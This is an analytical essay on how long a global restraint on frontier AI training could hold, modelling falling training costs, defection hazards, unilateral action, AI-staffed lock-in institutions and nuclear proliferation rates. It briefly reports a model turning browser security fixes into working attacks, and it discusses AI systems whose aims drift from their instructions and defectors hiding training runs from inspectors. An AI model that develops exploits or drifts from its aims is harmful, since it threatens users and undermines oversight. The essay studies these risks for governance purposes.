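Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. On narrower tests, its *Open-weight models* puts open models further behind, by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The overall estimate may understate the lag because developers can tune models to well-known tests. The head of the Chinese company Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

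If the leaders stopped, developers a few months behind could catch up in a few months, provided they kept up their pace without new models to learn from. A restraint would therefore have to bind these developers from its first day. Models that trail the leaders can also be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

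### Projecting the cost

The companies in the table can already pay. To estimate when others could, take the earlier cost formula and split its yearly factor of progress into a, the fall in the FLOP needed, and h, the rise in the FLOP that a dollar buys, both constant:

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ (a × h)ᵗ

The catch-up formula for the frozen leaders also gives the number of years until a given budget is enough, with the starting cost replacing the leaders' budget.

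Grok 4 had the largest run in Epoch AI's table, so it makes a cautious starting point. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 347 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour that costs $694 million, and at October's $2.74 it costs $951 million, so $1 billion is a reasonable round figure. Denain and Wu allow for lower chip utilisation, at 15% to 35% of the advertised speed, and for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Their assumptions give a range of $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion.

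The table below shows how long it takes for the cost to fall from $1 billion to $10 million, which a medium-sized company or a well-funded laboratory could pay, and to $10,000, which many individuals could pay. Researchers disagree widely about the algorithmic rate. A factor of 3 a year is close to the long-run estimate for 2012 to 2023, 1.9 is the estimate for constant compute, and 1.1 represents a restraint under which little research continues. For hardware, 1.41 a year means a doubling every two years, and 1 means chips stop improving and their price stays the same.

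| Algorithms, yearly factor | Hardware, yearly factor | Years to $10 million | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.41 | 4.7 | 11.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.41 | 10.5 | 26 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 48 | 121 |

These figures are illustrations, since rates of progress may not stay constant for a century. In these examples, a restraint gains decades only by holding back both algorithms and hardware. Freezing hardware delays the fall in cost to $10 million by only one year if algorithms improve threefold a year, but by 38 years if they improve by a factor of 1.1 a year. If algorithms slow but hardware isn't frozen, the cost still reaches $10 million in about a decade.

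When progress is slow, small differences in its rate can change the wait by decades. If hardware were frozen and algorithms improved by 5% a year instead of 10%, the wait would be 94 years instead of 48. Nobody could know in advance which of those two rates would hold, and a government might struggle to tell them apart even after several years.

The starting cost also matters much more when progress is slow. A defector could use the cheapest known recipe instead of repeating xAI's run. If Kimi K2.5 is as good as Grok 4, that recipe cost about $11 million in computing, and even at the slowest rate in the table, the cost would fall to $10 million after about one year instead of 48. An individual could afford it after about 74 years instead of 121. These reductions in time are too large if Moonshot relied on Claude's answers and a defector had no equivalent source.

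Counting the cost of the whole programme, not just the final training run, makes the dates later. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing. If a defector also had to pay for the other nine tenths, the dates would be 1.6 years later in the fastest case and 24 years later in the slowest. This uncertainty, like the earlier one, hardly matters at today's pace but becomes important under an effective restraint.

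### Where the cost stops falling

Reaching $10,000 takes a 100,000-fold improvement, and physical limits rule out some ways of getting it. If hardware is frozen, algorithms have to supply all of it, shrinking the run from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. In the brain comparison, a human upbringing took about 10²⁴ operations, with a range from 10²² to 10²⁶. All three frozen-hardware entries (10.5, 17.9 and 121 years) therefore assume a learning method that needs less computing than even the lowest estimate for the brain. If training can't go below 10²⁴ FLOP, the cost on today's chips stops falling at about $1.9 million, and an individual with $10,000 could never afford it.

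In the 26-year entry, algorithms contribute little, so chips would have to become about 8,200 times as cheap per operation. But even at the estimated energy limit of current chip technology, the electricity for such a run would cost about $10,000, leaving no money in the budget for the chips.

The two remaining entries for individuals are more plausible. The run would need about 8 × 10²² FLOP after 8 years at yearly factors of 3 and 1.41, and about 3 × 10²³ after 11.7 years at 1.9 and 1.41. Both figures are below the middle estimate for the brain but within the range of estimates. The comparison with the brain is also uncertain, because a model like Grok 4 falls short of a person in many ways and might need less training.

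The $10 million entries pass these checks easily. Even with hardware frozen, they require a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Kimi K2.5 used. So the limits may keep individuals from training such models, but they do very little to stop companies.

### Starting later, from a costlier model

A long reflection would probably begin with models far more capable than Grok 4. If a tenth of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 went to final training runs, they would cost $5 billion. If that figure kept tripling every year, it would reach $100 billion in under three years.

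If a restraint begins with a single run at that price, every date in the table is later by the number of years in its "$10 million" column, because the cost has to fall by another factor of 100. At yearly rates of 3 and 1.41, a company with $10 million could afford the run after 6.4 years and an individual after 11.2. At 1.9 and 1.41, the waits are 9.3 and 16.4 years, and at 1.1 with frozen hardware they are 97 and 169. A model that needs far more training may also have a higher floor, so the later dates might never arrive.

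Starting at a higher cost keeps more actors out at first, since few governments could afford $100 billion for one training run. But if the cost fell at the fastest rates, it would be back to $1 billion after 3.2 years, and a defector could then train a model much more capable than Grok 4.

Whether the extra years are worth having depends on how capable a model an irreversible project needs. If it needs the full ability of the $100 billion model, the higher price does delay a defector. If a weaker model would do, the defector can train only that, and the leaders' later work makes it cheaper by adding to the stock of known methods. In that case, a government that lets the race run on to raise the price of matching the frontier would only shorten the time it has.

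### How a fixed limit on compute erodes

Lawmakers have mostly written AI thresholds in FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's Senate Bill 1047 both used 10²⁶, though President Trump later revoked the order and California's governor vetoed the bill. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend such thresholds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* because a developer can estimate compute before training and a regulator can verify it afterwards. They recommend using a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it as algorithms improve.

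A restraint would use the number as a ban, so failing to update it would have worse consequences. The time until a forbidden capability fits under a fixed limit is

years = ln(FLOP needed at the start ÷ limit) ÷ ln a

Some proposals for a halt include a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A capability that needed 10²⁷ FLOP when the restraint began would fit under that limit after 6.3 years if algorithms improved threefold a year, after 10.8 years if they improved 1.9-fold, and after 72 years if they improved 1.1-fold. Better hardware would not shorten these times, because the limit counts operations and not dollars, but it would let more actors afford a run under the limit. If chips also improved by 41% a year, the price of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall from $1.9 million to about $220,000 over the 6.3 years of the fastest case.

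Limits set in dollars become outdated faster. The final version of the California bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A run of that size costs about $190 million at October's price. With chips improving by 41% a year, the same run would cost less than $100 million in under two years, and the bill would no longer cover it.

Regulators could keep a capability out of reach by dividing the compute limit by a large enough factor every year. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of 3 would bring the limit down to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after ten years, which a single H100 can perform in about 12 hours. A rule that strict would cover student projects. With a factor of 1.1, the limit would still be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and very few people would notice the change.

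The lowest limit regulators would ever need is the floor for a capability, meaning the fewest operations that could ever train a model to have it. If the floor is 10²⁴ operations, a limit just below that would work indefinitely. If it is 10²², a limit that seemed safe for the first decade would later allow someone to train such a model. Estimates based on the brain are consistent with either figure.

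A defector can also reduce the computation it needs by training on another model's answers, because the operations that went into that model do not count towards the defector's total. A fourfold reduction, in line with Epoch AI's rough estimate, would equal about two years of progress at 1.9× a year, gained all at once.

### Why money is not enough

A $1 billion training run would cost a country with a $500 billion economy 0.2% of one year's output, so dozens of governments could have afforded to match Grok 4 at the outset. Yet Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Requirements other than money must have stopped the other countries, and a restraint would depend on how long those requirements keep doing so.

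Chips are the most obvious obstacle for a developer that has the money. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 53,000 H100s for nine months, and few sellers could fill such an order without their government's knowledge. Export controls already hold back Chinese companies that have the money, although Epoch AI notes that they could smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Mistral had unusually good connections, which a defector could not expect. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, and Samsung, one of the three large memory producers, led its last two funding rounds.

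A patient defector would need fewer chips. Epoch AI finds that training runs longer than about nine months are usually poor value, partly because a developer who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, can finish first. A restraint that froze progress would remove this reason to hurry. About 4,000 H100s could complete the run in ten years, if the owner replaced the ones that failed. Mistral's 4,000 newer chips, each about two and a half times as fast, could do it in about four years.

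A developer that needs fewer chips also needs less electricity. The 53,000 H100s would draw about 37 megawatts, before cooling. The industry is moving toward much larger sites, and IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral plans a total capacity of one gigawatt by 2030. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that shortages of energy or data will slow progress before 2030. That concern applies to ever larger models, whereas a defector aiming for a fixed level of capability needs less power each year. After a hundredfold fall in the compute needed, 530 chips would be enough for a nine-month run and would use about as much electricity as 300 American homes.

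Training data is cheap to store but hard to prepare. At about four bytes per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would fit on half a dozen large hard drives, and a copy made before the restraint would still be readable decades later if its owner looked after it. But developers have been using more data, and Epoch AI found that training tokens per active weight in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Modern models also learn from exercises that a computer can mark, and somebody has to build these. Collections of data and exercises would probably get cheaper during a long period of restraint, because people could copy old ones and add to them.

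A defector could add answers from permitted models to its training data. Anthropic says that MiniMax, for example, collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. The models' owners could watch for collection on that scale, but they could not recall text that users had already published. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu treat this as very weak evidence of deliberate copying, since the model may have picked it up from AI-written pages on the web.

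Skilled people may be the only requirement that doesn't get cheaper. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so a team of a hundred costs $10 million to $35 million a year. Experience could also become scarcer. Several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1, but they had teams who trained large models for a living. Thirty years into a restraint, most such people would have retired, and a defector might have to rely on AI systems with built-in limits that prevent them from doing the work.

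The risk of discovery depends on all the other requirements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, which may be hard to find. They also warn that a well-funded state trying to cheat could split a large run across several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres. A project that needed only 530 chips would fit into one site about a tenth of that size. Inspectors will have better instruments by then, but many more places to check.

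People can expose a secret project even if its chips go undetected, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of reporting the project in any year. A team of a hundred then has a 37% chance of getting through the year without a report, and a team of ten has a 90% chance. If AI systems let ten people do the work of a hundred, the project becomes cheaper and much harder to discover.

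States have an advantage that cheaper computing does not give companies or small groups. A government that trains a forbidden model controls its own police and can refuse entry to foreign inspectors, though refusing would look suspicious. A company or small group first has to hide from its own government.

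## How small yearly chances of defection add up

Even if each of these actors is very unlikely to defect in any given year, a restraint that lasts centuries gives all of them many opportunities. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines run, is a way to calculate how these yearly probabilities combine.

### Hazard and survival

Write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t, the yearly chance of failure for a restraint that has held until then. The survival probability S(T) is the chance that it is still holding after T years. To get from one to the other, divide the T years into very short steps of length dt. The restraint gets through a single step with probability 1 − h(t) dt. It has to get through all of them, so these probabilities multiply, and as the steps get shorter the product approaches

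S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral is the total hazard up to year T. If the hazard rate is constant, the total is h × T and the probability of survival falls exponentially.

| Hazard rate per year | Still holding after 50 years | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% | 0.005% |
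| 5% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.00003% | practically 0 |

If the chance that a defection ends the restraint is 1% a year, the restraint has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 5% chance of lasting three. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the yearly chance of defection can be only about 0.1%. For a 90% chance of lasting through the 10,000 years of debate that MacAskill once proposed, it can be only about 1 in 95,000. Nobody could confirm a chance that low by observation, because a decade without a defection is likely even at 1% a year.

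Planners who want better than even odds can count on a restraint for much less time. If the yearly chance of defection is constant, a restraint has an 80% chance of lasting about a third as long as it has a 50% chance of lasting. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the same ratio for AI systems working on long tasks. At a 1% chance of defection a year, a restraint has a 50% chance of lasting 69 years, an 80% chance of lasting 22 years and a 90% chance of lasting ten and a half years.

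Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that an agreement between the United States and China would "probably" fall apart if the parties did nothing with it for fifty years. If "probably" means a chance of more than half, the average hazard is at least 1.4% a year. His estimate includes every way the agreement could end, such as a quarrel over something unrelated to AI. Hazards from different causes add, so a restraint could have a high hazard rate even if no one defected.

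### Four parts of the hazard

The part of the hazard that comes from defection depends on four quantities:

h = n × a × s × f

Here n is the number of actors that can train the model, a is the chance that each of them tries in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone stops it, and f is the chance that a success ends the restraint. Suppose five states can train the model, each has a 2% chance of trying in a given year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and half of the successes end the restraint. Each state then adds 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1% to the yearly chance that the restraint ends, and together they add about 0.5%.

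Halving any of the four quantities halves the hazard, so export controls that reduce n and inspections that reduce s can reduce it equally. Falling costs increase n directly and increase s by making projects smaller and harder to find. They may also increase a, since an actor risks less money on an attempt. Only f may fall, if the restraint lets the defenders' systems improve.

A model of the same kind already exists for biotechnology. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, assumed that E people or groups each have a means to end civilisation and that each uses it with probability P in a year. His P covers every reason for use, including malice, folly and accident. The chance that civilisation survives y years is then

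C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P). To estimate E, he counted the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) takes that number and supposes that each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation. The median survival time is then 3.8 years. If making a plague also required a lot of money, so that only 2,755 organisations could do it, the median would be 251 years. The one-in-a-million chance is an assumption, but the ratio between the two medians doesn't depend on it. The need for money makes the median survival time about 66 times as long by excluding more than 98% of those with the knowledge. Falling training costs would gradually remove this kind of protection.

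### When the number of able actors grows

If the five states in the example remain the only able actors, the restraint has a 78% chance of lasting fifty years. If their number doubles every decade and each newcomer is as likely to defect as the original five, the total hazard over fifty years is

0.005 × (10 ÷ ln 2) × (2⁵ − 1) ≈ 2.24

and the chance of survival is exp(−2.24), or 11%.

| Year | Able actors, if they double every decade | Still holding, if there are always five | Still holding, if they double |
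|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 95% | 93% |
| 20 | 20 | 90% | 81% |
| 30 | 40 | 86% | 60% |
| 40 | 80 | 82% | 34% |
| 50 | 160 | 78% | 11% |

The two cases look alike for the first decade or two, so the authorities could learn little from early success about which one they were in. The chance that the restraint has failed reaches 50% after 139 years with five actors, but after 34 years with a growing number. Slower growth also matters over longer periods. In Sotos's model, if the number of able actors grows by 1% a year, a civilisation's median survival time falls from 600 years to about 190.

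A doubling every decade is slow compared with the fall in costs. If the number of actors who can pay is inversely proportional to the price, it doubles whenever the price halves. Even in the slowest of the earlier cost projections, with chips frozen and algorithms improving by 10% a year, the price halves in about seven years.

However, the example probably exaggerates the danger from newcomers. Most of the universities and companies that could one day train such a model would never consider it, while the first few states able to do it include military rivals with strong motives. If the average chance of defection per actor fell by about 7% a year, that would cancel the doubling and keep the total hazard at 0.5%. The doubling also can't continue forever, because after three centuries there would be over five billion able actors. Sotos warns that his growth model stops making sense over long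 periods.

### Shared fears and shared crises

Adding the actors' chances together assumes that they decide independently. In practice, they may all hold back for the same reason, such as a fear of losing control of what they build. If five states always made the same choice, their combined chance of defecting would be 0.1% a year, the same as for one state, and adding more such states would not raise it. Restraint would then have a 95% chance of lasting fifty years.

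A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its *AI 2040* scenario asked how reliable such a fear would be. The commenter imagined the American and Chinese governments both knowing of an algorithm so efficient that either could secretly run superhuman systems. Each would have to fear those systems enough to refuse to run them, even though the other might be running them. The commenter thought this "not impossible" but much harder to achieve than the worry needed to accept mutual inspections.

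A shared fear can also disappear everywhere at once. If researchers showed convincingly that people could control very capable systems, every government would learn of it within days, and all of them would have less reason to hold back.

Crises have a similar effect. Suppose that once in fifty years, on average, a war or economic collapse raises each of the five states' chance of defecting from 0.1% to 10% for a year. The chance that at least one defects in that year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Averaged over all years, crises would then contribute about 0.8 percentage points to the annual risk, and ordinary years about 0.5. An estimate based only on decades without a crisis would therefore miss most of the risk.

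### The unilateralist's curse

Defectors need not be selfish or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. In one example, any of twenty advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so its judgment alone determines the outcome for the whole world.

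In the mathematical version, a project has a true value V, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, then

chance that at least one actor goes ahead = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty. Whether anyone goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows, even though the average estimate of a large group would be nearly right.

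A long restraint would give well-meaning actors many reasons to think that defecting would do good. A forbidden model might cure diseases or prevent a war, and Alexander argues that the risks AI could protect against, such as engineered pandemics, accumulate while people wait. A government could eventually conclude, sincerely, that waiting longer was more dangerous than building the model.

The model describes a single decision, so its implications for a century depend on how often actors change their minds. If every government formed a new opinion each year, with a new random error, one would soon go ahead. If opinions were stable, the governments that refused in the first year would keep refusing, and most of the later risk would come from new leaders and from actors who could newly afford to train a model. Falling costs would then keep the risk up by adding such actors, even if everyone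 who could already afford it had settled on restraint.

A careful actor can correct for the curse by asking why it would be the only one who wants to go ahead. Most likely, its estimate of the project's value is too high. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where good and bad projects are equally common, the best rule for two actors is to act only if the estimate exceeds 0.54, and for four actors the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw of collective action in general, when agents who reason this way largely avoid it. That is correct, but a restraint fails if even one able actor doesn't reason this way. An actor also needs to know roughly how many others there are to set the right threshold, and during a restraint that number would be changing and partly secret.

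Bostrom and colleagues also propose that actors defer to the group, for example by obeying existing laws or holding a majority vote. An international restraint would be such a rule. National laws would not be enough, because the nation that viewed a project most favourably would be the most likely to permit it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, objects that history does not support this advice. It cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that many important advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably disagreed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that society may have had other, stronger pressures against acting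 alone.

The objection is a good one against a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for irreversible projects. Others can correct a dissenter's mistake if it is reversible, so a society can tolerate many such mistakes for the sake of a few great successes. Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. They became the country's most hated pest, and nobody has managed to eradicate them.

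### When nobody knows the hazard rate

All the examples so far use a known hazard rate, but nobody would know the hazard rate of a real restraint. Suppose the evidence is evenly split between a rate of 0.1% and a rate of 5% a year. The average is 2.55%, and a restraint with that rate has an 8% chance of lasting a century. The correct answer is much higher:

½ × exp(−0.1) + ½ × exp(−5) ≈ 46%

Using the average rate gives the wrong answer because a restraint can fail only once. If the true rate is 5% a year, the restraint will probably fail within the first few decades, and later risk makes no difference. If the true rate is 0.1% a year, it has a 90% chance of lasting the century. The low-rate case accounts for nearly all of the 46% chance that the restraint lasts that long.

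Known differences in P between independent actors make survival less likely than Sotos's simple formula suggests, because one very determined actor can end everything however cautious the others are. But uncertainty about a rate that all the actors share makes survival more likely, as in the example above, although Sotos writes that a spread in P always makes it less likely.

A long record of success makes the low rate more believable. The next table applies Bayes' rule to the same example, reweighting each possible rate by how probable it made survival up to that point.

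| Years the restraint has held | Chance that the true rate is 0.1% | Expected hazard in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.55% |
| 10 | 62% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 73% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.14% |

Each restraint's true hazard stays constant in this table, but the expected hazard falls over time because most restraints with the high rate fail early. Sozou (1998) used this effect in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* to explain why people discount distant rewards less steeply than a constant risk would justify.

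If people are unsure over a whole range of rates, the effect on very long periods is larger still. Suppose that the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. Averaging over them gives

S(T) = 1 ÷ (1 + m × T)

If the yearly rate of defection is uncertain, with a mean of 1%, restraint has a 9% chance of lasting a thousand years, compared with 0.005% if the rate is known to be 1%. Most of that 9% comes from the possibility that the rate was very low from the beginning.

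Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, showed that uncertainty about the hazard rate can make things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer still, even where the hazard is constant or rising. This is encouraging for a restraint, whose hazard would probably rise as training costs fell, but only if the rise is not too fast. Suppose that the hazard starts at either 0.01% or 0.5% a year, with equal probability, and doubles every decade either way. At the start, the restraint has a 53% chance of lasting fifty years. If it does last, the lower starting rate becomes 90% likely, yet the chance of another fifty years is only 21%. Fifty years of success would suggest that the restraint had been strong when training was expensive, but the people relying on it by then would still be in more danger than those who relied on it at the start.

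### The condition for lasting indefinitely

A restraint with any constant hazard will eventually fail. To have some chance of lasting forever, it needs a total hazard over all time that is finite:

∫₀^∞ h(t) dt < ∞

The hazard has to fall towards zero fast enough for its total over time to stay finite. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, considered a hazard that declines as k × t^(−α), where k and α are constants. Its total is finite only if α is greater than 1. A hazard that declines as 1/t falls just too slowly, because its total grows with the logarithm of time and eventually passes any limit.

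In the next table, the hazard is 1% a year for the first fifty years and then follows one of three paths.

| Hazard after year 50 | Still holding after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t | 43% | 14% | 4% | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t² | 47% | 38% | 37% | 37% |

Over a century, the three paths give similar results, so the success of a reflection of that length depends mainly on the early hazard, not on whether the total hazard is finite. A finite total becomes important for the reflections of thousands or millions of years that some philosophers have suggested. Even then, a 1/t decline can be good enough if it starts early. If the hazard were 1% in the first year and then fell as 1/t, the restraint would have an 87% chance of lasting a million years.

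The yearly risk could also shrink by a constant percentage. *Survival Strategies* (2008) shows that surviving forever is then as likely as surviving a fixed number of years at the starting risk. This number of "years at risk" is 1 ÷ (1 − b), where b is each year's risk divided by the previous year's. A risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% a year is equivalent to fifty years at 1%, which gives a 61% chance of surviving forever. If it shrinks by only 0.5% a year, the equivalent is two hundred years and the chance falls to 13%.

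These declines are hard to achieve because the number of actors able to train capable models keeps growing. If that number doubles every decade, each actor's chance of defecting has to fall by 8.6% a year for the total chance to fall by 2% a year. After a century, each actor would have to be about 7,700 times less likely to defect than at the start. Better inspections might account for some of that reduction, but no inspection system has had to improve that much for that long.

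Sandberg and Armstrong's work on backup copies suggests a more hopeful approach. They ask how many copies of something valuable must exist for at least one to survive forever, if people replace lost copies and the copies face independent risks. The number needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. The same mathematics applies to layers of inspection. Suppose each layer independently misses one attempt in ten. If the authorities add a layer every time the age of the restraint increases fivefold, the hazard falls tenfold with each addition. That is faster than 1/t, so the total hazard over all time is finite. Adding a layer only at each twentyfold increase in age would be too slow to keep the total finite.

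Sandberg and Armstrong warn that independence is very hard to achieve in practice and that risks common to all the copies will probably dominate. Inspectors from different agencies may still use the same chip records. A defector who falsified those records would get past all of them, and a political collapse could remove every layer of inspection at once.

### Could AI-run institutions be stable enough?

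Human institutions change partly because people die, forget and disagree about what the founders meant. In *AGI and lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work that people can, could remove these causes of change. They say digital storage could preserve a detailed description of an institution's goals almost indefinitely, and that if people learned to align AI systems, they could staff the institution with systems that faithfully pursued those goals. If most of the world's economic and military powers supported such an institution and let it defend itself, they say, it could last for millions of years or longer.

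Suppose an archive holds five copies of a text, each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, and the archivists repair any damaged copy from a good one. The chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion. Finnveden and colleagues say that AGI would make it possible to preserve whole minds as well as writing. A forum post that restates their argument, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, compares this to asking the framers of the American constitution what they meant instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

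The second claim depends on unsolved problems. People's values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which change with experience. If the same is true of AI systems, a system that spends centuries learning may end up with different aims even if its written instructions stay the same. The institution could regularly compare its systems with stored originals and replace any that had changed. But frequent replacement would discard what the systems had learned, and if the originals shared a hidden flaw, every replacement would have it too, so keeping more copies wouldn't protect against it.

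Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, acknowledges that the idea of lock-in had little support when he relied on it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and says it rested partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and lock-in* covers the idea much more fully, but it is still an argument about what is possible, and nobody has observed an institution of this kind.

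The third claim matters most for a restraint, because an institution can keep its aims perfectly and still lose to a defector. It would have to reduce each actor's chance of defecting faster than cheaper training added actors. AI inspectors have one advantage over human ones, because cheaper computing also makes them cheaper to run, so their number could grow with the number of machines they had to check. But if the restraint also froze the institution's own systems, they would lose their lead over defectors, just as the frozen leaders did.

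Success would create a different danger, because an institution that nobody could remove might itself lock in the future too early. Its founders could instruct it to step down once people reached broad enough agreement. But they would have to define "broad enough" before the reflection began, and too strict a definition would give a minority the veto that Hanson feared.

Such an institution also can't reduce the risk in the years before it exists. In the example with a doubling number of actors, the restraint has an 81% chance of lasting until a handover to the institution in year 20, but only a 34% chance of lasting until a handover in year 40. Even if the institution then cut the hazard to 0.01% a year, the chance of completing the century would be about 80% with the earlier handover and still 34% with the later one. Waiting would give researchers more time to make sure that the systems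 were trustworthy, but in this example twenty more years of checking would reduce the restraint's chance of lasting until the handover by more than half.

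## What past restraints on dangerous technology show

The hazard rates in these examples were assumptions, but past attempts to restrain dangerous technology provide some real figures. Nuclear weapons provide the most, because historians know which countries tried to build them and roughly when they succeeded.

### How often able states built the bomb

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, therefore count a country as able to build weapons if it has had a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries had such a plant, and only ten of them built weapons. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, raises the number of able countries to 33.

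*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) also counts 31 countries, but it includes all those that at least explored a weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. More than half of the serious attempts therefore succeeded, far more than the one in ten assumed in the earlier example of five states. But many of the successes came before any treaty forbade them.

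Calculating a yearly rate also requires the number of countries at each date that could build weapons but had not yet done so. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that the number of countries running such plants rose until the early 1970s and then stayed fairly level, peaking at 22 in 1987. The table uses an assumed average of ten such countries before 1970 and twenty afterwards, minus those that already had weapons.

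| Period | New nuclear states | Able but unarmed states (rough average) | Yearly rate per able state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1969 | 6 (United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel) | 7 | 3.4% |
| 1970–1989 | 3 (India, South Africa, Pakistan) | 13 | 1.2% |
| 1990–2009 | 1 (North Korea) | 12 | 0.4% |
| 2010–2026 | 0 | 11 | 0% |

Since 1970, four states have acquired weapons in about 690 country-years, a rate of 0.6% a year for each able state. With only four cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.5%. If five states could train a forbidden model, each succeeded at the 0.6% rate, and half of the successes ended the restraint, the restraint would have a 1.5% chance of ending each year. Its chance of lasting fifty years would be 47%, compared with 78% in the earlier example. With eleven able states, that chance would be 19%.

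Nuclear restraint survived all four of these cases. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that most observers give the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty the main credit for halting the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty had 57 members at the end of 1970 and has 191 today. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974, only four years after the treaty took effect, but this single success did not end the restraint. South Africa, one of the four cases, later dismantled its half-dozen weapons.

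### When enrichment became cheap

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and a typical bomb needs about 90%. In a gas centrifuge, a rotor spins a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules gather near the wall. Operators draw off the gas nearer the centre, which contains a little more uranium-235, and feed it into the next machine. They repeat this through a long chain of centrifuges.

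R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who once advised the US State Department, has measured how much easier this made enrichment. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes his comparison. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

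The Oak Ridge plant cost about $500 million, or almost $7 billion in 2014 money. It was meant to produce more than one bomb's worth of material a year, so the two prices aren't strictly comparable, but the cost of getting started fell more than 300-fold in about seventy years. If the cost of AI training falls 3.92-fold a year, as assumed earlier, the same reduction would take a little over four years.

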